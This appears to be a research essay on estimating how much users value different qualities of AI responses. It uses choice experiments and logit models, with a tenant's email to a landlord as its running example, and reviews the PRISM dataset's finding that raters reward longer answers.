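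Suppose most drafts that cite the right clause are long, because the model quotes the lease, and most short drafts get the clause wrong. If tenants prefer the long drafts, they care more about the clause than about brevity, but their choices give little evidence of how much they value either one alone. If the two requirements have a correlation of −0.9 across the differences between drafts, the variance of each estimated weight is roughly five times what it would be with no correlation, so a developer would need about five times as many choices for the same precision.

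More data can fix that problem, but not the effect of unmeasured qualities. A stronger model may cite the right clause of the lease and also write more persuasively. Unless the analyst measures persuasiveness, the estimated weight on citing the right clause will include the effect of both. In an experiment, whoever writes the drafts decides which ones cite the right clause, so those drafts need not also be more persuasive.

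### An experiment on drafts of an email

To run a choice experiment on AI responses, a developer needs drafts that differ only in the chosen requirements. Experiments on apps and credit cards are easy because the experimenter can show a table of features. The tenant could also choose from a table ("right clause, 200 words, cold tone"), but would have to imagine the email, which is part of the problem with ratings. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, adds that tables may lead people to judge each attribute separately, or to look at one or two and ignore the rest.

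Brauner's open-source platform can replace the table with text. The researcher lists the attributes and writes a base prompt, and a language model turns each combination of levels into a short description, typically three to five sentences. The researcher can add hints that only the model sees, such as what "cold" means, and can delete a bad description and generate another. The platform saves all the descriptions and prompts so others can check them. Brauner demonstrated the platform in a study that showed 55 participants pictures of care robots, so the study does not test whether written descriptions differ only as intended.

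Language models do not reliably change one attribute of a text without changing others. Making the tenant's email friendlier, for instance, will probably make it longer and might soften "by Friday" into "whenever you can." *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a model rewrite answers so that one attribute gets worse and the others change as little as possible, but treats the results as approximations because perfect versions can't be produced.

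*RATE* (2024) offers a way to detect such changes. A model rewrites each text to change an attribute, such as turning a negative film review into a positive one, and then rewrites the result to change it back. If the first rewrite changed only the sentiment, a reward model should give the final texts the same scores as the originals. If the scores differ, rewriting must have changed something else, perhaps by tidying the grammar.

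The experimenter can apply this to the tenant's email by never showing an original draft. The model would rewrite a cold draft to be friendly, then rewrite the friendly version to be cold again, and the tenant would choose between the two rewrites. Both have been through the model, so a general polish would not favor either. This does not remove side effects of friendliness itself, such as extra words, so a program can count the words, and a judge or a person can confirm that both versions have the same deadline and clause. The writer should also start with a draft of about 90 words, so that the friendly version can stay under 120.

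Some requirements are hard to separate even in principle. The writer has to add something to make an email too long. If the extra 80 words explain the tenant's rights, the draft may become more useful, and if they are padding, the coefficient for length partly measures a dislike of padding. The writer should copy what the model adds when it goes over the limit.

The clause poses the opposite problem, because the tenant may not notice that it is wrong. The coefficient would then be close to zero even if the tenant were about to go to court. A note under each draft could mark the citation as correct or incorrect, though it would also draw attention to the clause. The note still seems worth adding, because the purpose is to learn how much a correct citation matters to the tenant, and the judge can check the citation itself.

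Finally, the person who made the request should make the choices. A hired annotator who reads the same drafts does not know whether the landlord is the tenant's friend, so their choices would reflect a guess about the tenant, much as weights from a language model do. But twelve pairs of 120-word drafts come to 2,880 words, which is a lot for the tenant to read for one short email. A developer could instead ask many tenants to make a few choices each and pool the results, but the pooled weights would describe tenants in general.

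### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

Adaptive designs reduce the burden by using each answer to choose the next question. Richard Johnson's program for adaptive conjoint analysis, one of the methods in the laptop bag study, has done this for products since the 1980s. It first asks about importance, then shows pairs of products that usually differ in only two or three attributes.

The polyhedral method from the same study picks questions that rule out as many sets of weights as it can, and the tenant's email shows how much a few such questions can reveal. This example leaves out the repair request, which every draft will meet, and assumes that the weights for the clause, friendliness and length add up to 1. It also assumes that every possible set of weights is equally likely before the first question.

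Asking the tenant to choose between Response 1 and Response 2 first is risky because the answer may rule out little. If the tenant picks Response 1, the clause must have more than half of the total weight, which rules out three quarters of the possible weightings, but picking Response 2 rules out only one quarter. It is safer to start with two drafts that are both too long, one with the right clause and one that is friendly, because either choice rules out half.

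Suppose the tenant picks the clause. The best second choice to offer is then Response 1 against Response 2, because exactly half of the remaining possibilities give the clause more weight than the other two requirements combined. After the tenant picks Response 1, a third choice between a friendly draft and a short one, both with the wrong clause, halves the possibilities again. If the tenant had picked friendliness first, the program would have offered a different second choice, between a friendly draft and one that is short and has the right clause.

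If the tenant picks the friendly draft, one eighth of the original possibilities remain. Their center gives the clause a weight of 0.67, friendliness 0.25 and length 0.08. The tenant's actual weights, excluding the repair request, are 0.64, 0.21 and 0.14, so the estimate is close after three choices.

This version of the method assumes that the tenant's answers always match their weights, so a single mismatch would permanently rule out the true weights. Under the logit model with the tenant's coefficients, all three answers would match the weights only 29% of the time. A more careful program would therefore treat each choice as evidence. It would start with a probability for every set of coefficients, multiply each by the logit probability of the tenant's choice under those coefficients, rescale the results to sum to 1, and pick the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.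 An unusual answer would then skew the estimates only until later answers outweighed it.

An experimenter can also use the answers to decide when to stop. With ordinary statistics, checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look convincing produces too many false findings. Molitor and colleagues replace the usual confidence intervals with wider ones that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. In common settings, the chance of stopping early was often above 50%, and the sample size often fell by more than 25% on average. A developer who pools choices from many tenants could stop as soon as the intervals around the coefficients are narrow enough to tell whether the clause outweighs length and friendliness combined.

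## Do choice experiments measure what people care about?

Choosing between two drafts forces the tenant to make a trade-off, but the choice is only hypothetical if the researcher deletes both drafts afterwards. People may choose differently when they don't have to live with the result. They may also read carelessly, or look at only one requirement because that is quicker. Problems like these can make the estimated weights less precise or bias them in a particular direction. Bias is worse because collecting more choices doesn't remove it.

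### Choices with nothing at stake

Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 studies that looked for it, and the results varied by field. Seven of the ten health studies found little or none. Eleven of the 18 consumer studies, which were mostly about food, found strong evidence of it, as did nearly all of the 14 transport studies.

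One cause is that people don't have to pay when they say yes to a hypothetical question. In an experiment on donations to restore land after a wildfire, people agreed to pay three times as often when no money would change hands. This error hardly matters for the landlord email, because the tenant has to send one draft or another. A rubric needs to reflect how much of one requirement a user would give up for another, and hypothetical choices seem to measure that more accurately. In studies of steak and salmon, hypothetical choices exaggerated how much people would pay for the food as a whole, but showed no significant bias in how much extra they would pay for a particular attribute. Haghani and colleagues found the same pattern in many other studies.

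One exception is an experiment on waiting times by Krčál and colleagues (2019). It had two versions, identical except that in one of them people actually had to wait and actually got the money. The value of waiting time estimated from the hypothetical choices was only 70% of the value estimated from the real ones. An error like this, in the rate at which people trade time for money, would carry over into a rubric.

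Hypothetical answers may also be biased towards what people feel they ought to value. Aoki and colleagues (2010) gave people information about food products before they chose. Information about taste had more influence on people who had to buy and eat the food, while information about health risks had more influence on those only imagining the purchase. In another pair of experiments, hypothetical choices were biased when the money went to a wildlife campaign but not when it went towards a voucher. Similarly, a tenant filling in a survey might give more weight to friendliness than one who has just spent three nights without heating.

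One remedy is to give the choices real consequences. *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, by Min Ding and colleagues, reports an early test of this in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. People's choices between dinner specials predicted their later choices better when the initial choices had real consequences. In *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, Wlömert and Eggers studied 2,679 music consumers before the launch of a streaming service. Choices with real consequences better predicted what the same people did five months after the launch.

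Researchers usually can't produce every version of a product that appears in an experiment. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) describes a method that needs only one real version. The researcher uses a person's choices to estimate what that version is worth to them, then draws a price at random. If the price is below the estimate, the person has to buy. Exaggerating could make them overpay and understating could make them miss a bargain, so the best strategy is to answer honestly. In a test with iPod packages, the method predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint study. A chatbot could similarly use the tenant's choices to infer how much weight they give each requirement, then send the draft that scores best under those weights.

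When researchers can't attach real consequences to choices, they use instructions instead. The second part of the review by Haghani and colleagues covers 56 studies of ten kinds of remedy. The most common is "cheap talk", a script that explains hypothetical bias to people before the survey and asks them to choose as they would in real life. It has often reduced the amounts people say they would pay, but when Moser and colleagues (2013) checked it against real purchases of apples, the reductions were statistically insignificant for most attributes.

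### Separating weights from noise

Hypothetical and real choices also differ in how noisy they are, which is the finding on which studies from different fields agree most. Noise matters because of how the logit model works. Writing the model with an explicit scale factor $\lambda$, which is high when choices are consistent and low when they are noisy, gives

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2)=\sigma\big(\lambda(V_1-V_2)\big)$$

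The analyst can estimate only the product of $\lambda$ and each coefficient. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out in 1993 that this makes it a mistake to compare two groups' coefficients directly.

Suppose a second tenant has the same priorities as the first but chooses more erratically, with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 instead of 1. All the estimated coefficients are then half as large, and the probability of picking Response 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.60. The clause's weight is still 0.45 (0.9 out of 2.0), so the halved coefficient doesn't mean that this tenant cares half as much about the clause. Comparing people therefore requires ratios of coefficients rather than raw coefficients.

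To test for real differences, Swait and Louviere therefore fit both groups with the same coefficients, letting only the scale factor differ, and check whether separate coefficients would fit significantly better. If a third tenant had coefficients of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, no single factor could turn them into the first tenant's, so the two must have different priorities. Mark and Swait (2004) compared physicians' hypothetical prescriptions of medicines for alcoholism with their actual ones and found that the coefficients were equal up to scale, so the hypothetical choices would have given the right weights even though they gave the wrong probabilities.

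Noise still increases the number of choices an experimenter needs. If noise halves the coefficients, the experimenter needs about three and a half times as many choices for the same relative precision, for a pair like Response 1 and Response 2.

The noise must also affect every requirement alike, or the ratios will change. If tenants can easily see whether an email is long but struggle to judge whether the clause is right, the coefficient for the clause shrinks more than the coefficient for length. The clause then gets less weight, and rescaling cannot correct this.

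### Slips, shortcuts and boredom

One way to measure noise is to ask the same question twice. If the logit model's random term is different each time, the first tenant would make the same choice between Response 1 and Response 2 both times only 57% of the time. If the random term reflects something stable, such as a phrase the tenant dislikes, the answer would never change.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran well-known experiments in political science and concluded that much of the variation in people's answers was random. Their correction treats each answer as having some probability $\tau$ of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. The share of people who answer a repeated question the same way is then

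$$a=(1-\tau)^2+\tau^2$$

If 75% of people repeat their answer, $\tau$ is about 0.15. Each attribute's average effect is multiplied by $1-2\tau$, or 0.71, so the clause's effect of 32 percentage points would show up as 23. Dividing by 0.71 recovers the original figure. The ratios between average effects need no correction, because every effect shrinks by the same proportion.

Coefficients from a logit model are more sensitive to slips, because slips have the largest effect on pairs where nearly everyone should agree. When tenants choose between a draft that meets all four requirements and one that meets none, 98.2% should pick the better draft. If one answer in ten is the opposite of what the tenant prefers, only 88.6% will, and the log-odds fall from 4.0 to 2.0. The log-odds of closer pairs fall by much less, so slips change the relative weights as well as the overall scale. Including a slip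 rate in the model corrects for this.

People also ignore some attributes, either because they don't care about them or because checking them is too much work. A coefficient of zero is correct only in the first case. A study of organic food by Bello and Abdulai (2016) suggests that effort is part of the reason. They tried cheap talk and "honesty priming", in which people first do a small word task that includes words such as "honest" and "sincere". Both significantly affected which attributes people ignored, which would be strange if indifference were the only reason for ignoring them.

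Analysts can ask people afterwards which attributes they ignored, or fit a model in which some people have a coefficient of zero for a given attribute, but neither method shows why people ignored it. For the landlord email, it would be better to ask the tenants who ignored the clause whether they would mind if it were wrong.

An extreme shortcut is to choose lexicographically, which means deciding by the most important attribute and using the others only to break ties. A tenant who puts the clause first in this way always picks the draft with the right clause, and the logit model then has no finite estimate for the clause's coefficient, because a larger value always fits better. Ordinary trade-offs can produce the same choices. With the first tenant's coefficients, a draft with the right clause beats a randomly chosen draft with the wrong one 82% of the time. Over eight such pairs, about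 a fifth of tenants with these coefficients would pick the right clause every time, even though they care about the other requirements.

Treating all these tenants' preferences as lexicographic, meaning that nothing could make up for losing the clause, would push the weight on the clause towards 1. Pooling their choices with other tenants' avoids this, as does a statistical model that pulls extreme individual estimates towards the average. The experimenter can also offer the clause only in a draft that runs to 600 words and insults the landlord, to see whether tenants still choose it. Someone who does either has an unusually strong preference for the clause or isn't reading the rest of the draft.

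The order of the options can also bias the results, because some people favor whichever draft comes first. In all four pairs from the earlier example, the first draft asks for the repair. An experimenter who always showed the drafts in that order would mistake a preference for the first position for a preference for the repair request. Randomizing the order solves this problem and has no drawback.

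The table shows the weights an analyst would estimate from those four pairs in each situation if a large group of tenants all had the first tenant's coefficients. The preference for the first draft adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing it.

| | A: repair | B: clause | C: length | D: friendly | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
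| One answer in ten is a slip | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Preference for the first draft | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Half of tenants ignore the clause | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Only ignoring the clause changes which response wins. The slips exaggerate Response 1's lead, which would do no harm here but could in a closer case.

Fatigue seems to be less of a problem than one might expect. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018) found only a limited decline in quality when people completed as many as 30 choices, far more than the eight to twelve questions that Dahan and colleagues suggested as a limit for repetitive surveys. But those 30 choices were between short tables of attributes, and 30 pairs of emails would be 7,200 words. Instructions may also lose their effect during a survey. In a study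 of environmental policies, the effect of honesty priming faded as people worked through the choices. The usual precautions are to ask each person for fewer choices and to show the pairs in random order, so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same pairs.

The number of levels the experimenter chooses for each attribute can also distort the weights. An attribute's importance is the gap between its best and worst levels, and random error widens that gap as the number of levels grows. Suppose a tenant doesn't care about length. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the estimated gap will average 1.13 standard errors with two lengths and 2.06 with four. The standard errors are also larger with four lengths, because each length appears half as often in the same number of choices. The experimenter can reduce the distortion by giving every attribute the same number of levels and by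 pooling many tenants' choices, which makes the errors smaller.

The range of the levels also has to match the failures in the model's drafts. If those failures vary, the developer can average the coefficients, weighted by how often each failure occurs. In the earlier example, the coefficient for length was 0.4 when the long drafts had 200 words and 1.6 when they had 600. If four fifths of the model's overlong drafts have about 200 words and the rest have about 600, the average coefficient is 0.64, and length should have a weight of 0.15. A developer who tested only 600-word drafts would give it a weight of 0.31.

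### Predicting what patients do

The health literature has the most systematic evidence on whether choice experiments predict real behavior. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six studies that used people's answers to predict whether they would accept something, such as a vaccination or a screening test, and then checked what they did. In the pooled results, the experiments correctly predicted 88% of the people who accepted (the sensitivity) but only 34% of those who declined (the specificity). The area under the curve, a summary of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60.

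High sensitivity is easy to achieve by predicting that nearly everyone will accept. Predicting acceptance for a random 88% of people would give a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 12%. The experiments' specificity was 22 points higher, which is better but not dramatically so. Their predictions were right for 75% of the 844 choices in the data. Predicting that everyone would accept would have been right slightly more often, since 76% did.

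*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) updated the analysis with ten studies. Sensitivity was 89%, specificity was 52%, and the area under the curve was 0.81. Much of this seemingly large improvement comes from three studies by the same research team. Without them, sensitivity is 85% and specificity is 39%, which is hardly different from the 2018 result. That specificity is 24 points higher than random guessing would achieve with the same sensitivity.

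Accuracy also varies widely between individual studies. One on colorectal cancer screening correctly predicted the choices of 90% of people overall but identified only 3 of the 48 who declined. Another, on flu vaccination, correctly predicted 94% of both those who accepted and those who declined. Both come from that same team, which in all three of its studies used a model that lets noise vary between people. The model may have raised specificity overall, although Zhang, Ho and colleagues caution that something else about the team's work could explain the result.

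These figures are weak evidence of how well choice experiments measure weights. An experiment can correctly measure how much someone cares about a vaccine's effectiveness and side effects even if that person then skips the appointment. All 14 studies in the 2025 review, including four that it could not pool, tested predictions of whether people accept or decline, the kind that hypothetical bias damages most. None tested whether the trade-offs between attributes matched those in real life.

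A Dutch study of how patients choose a hospital comes closest to testing the weights. The model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would go to the hospital with the best quality of care, but 21.7% did. Most went to hospitals the study described as nearby. For cataract surgery, the prediction was 53.6% and the actual figure was 34.4%. Patients may have overstated how much they cared about quality compared with distance. But the weights could still be right, because the experiment told patients each hospital's quality and they may not have known it when choosing in real life.

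Health is an imperfect guide to AI responses for other reasons too. Months can pass between the survey and the decision, and people who sincerely intend to do something often don't. In a study of childhood vaccination, the influence of partners, parents, friends and health professionals greatly outweighed the attributes of the vaccine. The tenant, by contrast, usually decides alone and sends the email a minute later. The health data are also somewhat doubtful, because several studies in the 2018 review followed up only a fraction of participants. Quaife and colleagues warn that the experiments would look more accurate than they are if people who accepted were easier to follow up.

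### Whether AI responses are an easier case

A choice between two drafts is less hypothetical than almost any other choice studied in this literature. The food researchers had to buy steaks and salmon to make their experiments real, whereas a chatbot can write both emails for almost nothing and send the one the tenant picks. The tenant also sees the emails themselves instead of descriptions, and Yue and Tong (2009) found that using real food products instead of pictures largely reduced hypothetical bias. Since the tenant has to choose one of the emails, the experiment doesn't depend on whether they would really accept one at all.

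The case against is that people can choose between emails without knowing whether they are accurate. A tenant notices the length and tone immediately but has to look up the lease to check the clause, and one who doesn't will compare the drafts as if they were equally accurate. With the first tenant's coefficients, tenants who notice the wrong clause pick Response 1 in 69% of cases, and those who don't notice pick it in only 27%. Response 2 will therefore win most of the choices unless at least 55% of tenants notice. This means the friendly email with the wrong clause could win even though every tenant would reject it if they knew about the error.

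Making the choice real would not solve this. It would give the tenant a reason to check, but a busy tenant may trust the model instead and see the consequences only when the landlord's lawyer replies. Delayed learning is a similar problem in markets. Araña and León (2013) used a choice experiment on corporate social responsibility to predict market shares. The predictions were very accurate at first, but the real shares later changed in ways the experiment could not reproduce.

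Showing people real output can even make the imbalance worse. Haghani and Sarvi (2018) compared hypothetical and real choices of evacuation routes and suggested that showing the scenarios as pictures may have made some attributes more noticeable and exaggerated their effect. An email similarly makes length and tone noticeable, while a table of features would give "right clause" as much space as "friendly tone".

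The setting probably favors choice experiments for requirements that people can see, such as length and friendliness. But the choices are likely to understate how much people care about facts, code and anything else that takes work to check. This is the strongest reason to add the note suggested earlier, which marks each draft's citation as correct or incorrect. Another option is to ask the tenant again a few weeks later, once they know how the landlord responded, although by then the answer may depend as much on the landlord as on the email.

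Developers have a further reason to worry about visible features, because raters may reward a longer response for reasons other than its content.

### Language models as respondents

If recruiting tenants is slow and expensive, a developer could ask a language model to play them. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using six published political science experiments with 13 set-ups in total. They gave a model each human participant's demographic details and the same choices that person had faced. They used five models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

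All five models passed the easiest test in every set-up. This test checked whether the options they chose contained each attribute level about as often as the options people chose. It was very easy to pass because it allowed a Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, of up to 0.3. If tenants chose between drafts at random, half of the chosen drafts would have the right clause, compared with 66% for the first tenant. The distance between those is only 0.12, so random choices would pass even on the tenant's most important requirement.

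The models did worse on the tests that matter more for weights. They usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but often not its size. Their typical error frequently exceeded 0.05, as large as the median effect in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. A rubric needs the relative sizes, because it is already clear that tenants prefer a correct clause to a wrong one. The estimates also differed between models by more than statistical uncertainty could explain, so the weights would depend on which model the developer used.

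Hung and colleagues required models to score 0.7 on a measure of accuracy when predicting individual people's choices, and no model did. This is a demanding standard because people are inconsistent. If people repeat their own answers 75% of the time, even a copy of the same person would match only 75% of their answers. But the models also did badly on differences between groups of people, where individual inconsistencies should largely average out.

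Hung and colleagues chose affordable models over the most advanced ones, so newer models may do better. But the six experiments were already published, and the models may have learned the results in training. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the agreement they found as an upper bound on how well these models can simulate people.

The results may have been poor partly because age, gender and similar details reveal little about what someone wants. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built a "digital twin" of each user from everything that user had written on the discussion site Reddit. Before each choice between two products, the model searched the user's writing for comments about the relevant attributes. The twins predicted the actual users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy. The researchers then had twins choose between computer monitors and used the choices to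 estimate the value of features such as panel type and resolution.

This is promising for preferences that people have written about. Someone who has complained about blurry screens for years will probably want a higher resolution. Similarly, a chatbot's record of past conversations with a tenant might show that they like short emails. It would show whether they expect a dispute with the landlord only if they had mentioned it. Without that information, a simulated tenant's choices are only a model's guess at the weights, and fitting a logit model to them doesn't make the guess better informed.

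Simulated tenants are more useful for designing the experiment than for replacing it. An efficient design needs rough guesses of the coefficients, which a model can supply within minutes, and bad guesses only make the experiment's estimates less precise.

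## Do people reward in AI responses what they say matters?

Asking users what matters to them is enough if they then reward the same things in responses. We can check whether they do with PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains data collected in late 2023 from 1,500 crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, who were paid £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes. Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was for an AI model to have certain qualities, such as being "factual and informative". They then wrote prompts on topics of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated their favorite opening answer on the same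 qualities and said how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

Kirk and colleagues noticed that these reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities people had stated beforehand. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined this mismatch using data from the 1,396 participants who went on to have conversations, including 29,347 rated responses from 21 models. They studied seven qualities: helpfulness, factuality, good writing, safety, creativity, covering several viewpoints, and reflecting the user's values.

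The stated priorities clustered near the top of the scale, as ratings usually do. Out of 100, helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and good writing 86.8. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore used relative priorities, calculated by subtracting each participant's average from each of their ratings and dividing by the spread of those ratings. This excluded 33 people who had rated all seven qualities the same.

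### What the ratings rewarded

Some people rate everything highly, and some prompts are easy to answer well. To remove both influences, Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared only responses that the same person had received to the same prompt:

$$y_j = a + \sum_k \beta_k x_{jk} + m_j + p_j + e_j$$

Here $y_j$ is a participant's rating of response $j$. The constant $a$ differs between conversations and accounts for anything that raises or lowers every rating in a conversation. $x_{jk}$ is how much of feature $k$ response $j$ has compared with the other responses, and $\beta_k$ is the weight on that feature. The terms $m_j$ and $p_j$ adjust for the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen, and $e_j$ is the residual.

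They measured twelve features of the text. Seven were proxies for the qualities in the survey, and the other five had no counterpart in the survey. For some of these features, the table shows the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation.

| Feature | Quality in the survey | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | 5.56 |
| Similarity of meaning to the prompt | helpfulness | 3.69 |
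| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | 1.93 |
| No truncation or repetition | good writing | 1.58 |
| Caution phrases | safety | 0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to stay within 50 words, partly so that length would not influence the ratings. The median response had 57 words. Among responses this short, a longer one may have room for a second fact or the other side of an argument, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer 600 words to 200. The twelve features, together with the model and the position, account for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings within a conversation.

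People favor longer answers in other datasets too. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) used a language model to judge which of two responses was more verbose and compared its judgments with people's choices. On the paper's scale, 0 means no relevant agreement beyond chance and 1 means complete agreement. In general Chatbot Arena data, verbosity scored 0.16 and factual correctness, also judged by the model, scored 0.11. In MultiPref, another collection of choices between responses, verbosity scored between 0.30 and 0.37 for the human annotators, with experts at the lower end.

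### Three ways to measure a quality

The weights above are averages over everyone. To let them vary with each participant's stated priorities, Chen, Zheng and Zhu replaced each weight $\beta_k$ with $\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$, where $S_{ik}$ is participant $i$'s relative priority for quality $k$. If $\gamma_k$ is positive, people who give quality $k$ higher priority also reward it more.

The answer depended on how they measured the quality. The table shows $\gamma$ in rating points, averaged over the seven qualities, and uses factuality as the example.

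| Measure | What it uses for factuality | Average $\gamma$ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | 0.09 (0.08) |
| Combination of features | All twelve features, weighted by how well they predict perceived factuality | 0.42 (0.12) |
| The model's reputation | How factual other participants found that model's answers | 0.93 (0.23) |

The text features were poor measures of the qualities they stood for, which weakens their apparent evidence against stated priorities. Counting numbers and capitalized words, for example, gives an email that cites the wrong clause as much credit as one that cites the right clause. Among participants' favorite answers, this count had almost no relationship with how factual people found them, so someone could care a great deal about accuracy without preferring answers with a higher count.

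Stated priorities did predict ratings when combined with the models' reputations. People who gave factuality higher priority gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found factual. This does not seem to be just a general preference for good models, even though a model that does well on one quality tends to do well on all of them. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, the average effect fell to −0.06. When they removed what the seven reputations had in common, a smaller but clear effect of 0.29 remained.

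The reputations have another advantage, whatever people mean by "factual", because each one averages many people's judgments, which removes much of the noise. The combination of features fell between the other two measures but did not differ significantly from either in a joint analysis. None of the three measures tests whether an answer was true. The finding is that people reward models reputed to have the qualities they say they want, and even that effect is small next to the 5.56 points for length.

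### Asking for a shorter answer

Participants also wrote feedback after each conversation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used a program to search this feedback for requests about answer length. It found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

These requests predicted how much weight people gave to length. Someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length an estimated 6.16 points less weight than someone who never mentioned it, enough to cancel the average preference for longer answers. When the estimate used only requests from earlier conversations, the difference was 3.50 points. The size of the effect is uncertain because the program caught only about a fifth of the requests, and about a quarter of those it flagged were mistakes.

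The relative priorities people gave in the survey did not detectably predict how much weight they put on length, which is not surprising because no slider mentioned length. This supports asking the tenant directly about the word limit instead of trying to infer its importance from how much they value "helpfulness".

### Do people know what drives their ratings?

One explanation for the mismatch is that people don't know what influences their own judgments. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that when people explain a choice, they often give a plausible theory about what should have mattered. Studies from that period also found that the weights people reported only partly matched the weights researchers inferred from their judgments.

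More recent evidence suggests that people know what matters to them better than earlier studies implied. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes described by nine attributes and then report how much weight they had given each one. In two experiments, the reported weights and the weights fitted to the choices had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86, while decision scientists had predicted 0.44. In a third experiment, about films, the correlation was 0.57.

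About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. Observers who saw all of a person's choices judged that person's weights less accurately than the person did. Morris and colleagues also criticize the older studies for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes, when only 40% of their own participants did.

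The experiment's conditions were close to ideal for self-knowledge. It named every attribute, told people to notice how they were choosing, and asked for their weights right after the choices. PRISM's participants, by contrast, stated general priorities before seeing any answers, and then had to judge for themselves how factual or helpful each answer was. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that tests of self-insight compare two attempts to recover a person's weights, one from their judgments and one from their own description. Either attempt can go wrong, so a mismatch does not by itself mean that people lack insight.

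### Judging accuracy by what is visible

A second explanation is that surveys and regressions measure different things. Psychologists describe the difference with Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person cannot see a quality such as accuracy directly and infers it from visible cues. The tenant might use the email's length, confident tone and inclusion of a clause number to judge whether the clause is right.

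Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks that researchers had analyzed this way. If the errors in the judgments are unrelated to whatever the cues fail to predict, accuracy is the product of three numbers:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s$$

Here $r_a$ is the correlation between the person's judgments and the truth. $R_e$ is how well the cues can predict the truth, $G$ is how closely the person's use of the cues matches the best use of them, and $R_s$ is how consistently the person applies their own weights. On average, $r_a$ was 0.55 and the other three were about 0.8. For the lease clause, $R_e$ could be much lower. If the visible features of an email have a correlation of 0.3 with whether the clause is right, $r_a$ cannot exceed 0.3, even for a perfectly consistent tenant who uses those features as well as possible.

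The model also explains how someone can reward length while caring about accuracy. The weight on length in their ratings is then

$$\beta_{\text{length}} = t + \sum_q v_q \lambda_q$$

where $t$ is their taste for length itself, $v_q$ is how much they value quality $q$, and $\lambda_q$ is how much extra length makes a response seem to have that quality. A tenant with no taste for long emails ($t=0$) would still reward them if they seemed more accurate.

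PRISM provides some evidence that this happens. Participants thought longer answers were more factual and covered more viewpoints, and they thought answers with lists and headings were more helpful. Their reasons for choosing an answer also matched their impressions of it much more closely than its measured features, although they gave the reasons and the impressions in the same set of questions after the conversation.

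But perceived accuracy probably does not explain the whole preference for length. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's largest estimate, one standard deviation of length raises perceived factuality by 0.16 standard deviations. For this effect to account for all 5.56 points, one standard deviation of perceived factuality would have to be worth about 35 points. The estimate of 0.16 may be too low, because participants judged the factuality of only their favorite answers, which they mostly rated highly. Even so, people probably valued longer answers for other reasons too, such as their coverage of more viewpoints.

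### Priorities that depend on the request

A third explanation is that people's priorities change with the request, so a single set of sliders cannot describe them. In PRISM, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those without a set theme, and it also rose with the length of the prompt. How much the tenant cares about the clause should vary even more, depending on whether there is a dispute.

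In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings may not reflect preferences at all. People answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. They may also interpret the same question differently, with one person taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Someone who always interprets it the same way will look consistent, so repeating the question does not reveal the problem.

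Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed PRISM and a dataset of harm ratings and found that inconsistent answers skewed in particular directions instead of canceling out. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response reflect stable preferences. Their criticism also applies to the sliders, which asked people about qualities of AI that many may never have thought about.

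Of the three explanations, poor measurement has the most support in PRISM, because stated priorities started to predict ratings once the measures came closer to what people perceived. The changing weight on length shows that context also matters. PRISM provides the least evidence about self-knowledge. Testing that explanation would require accurate measures of the qualities and many more choices from each person.

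### A reader's choices against a survey

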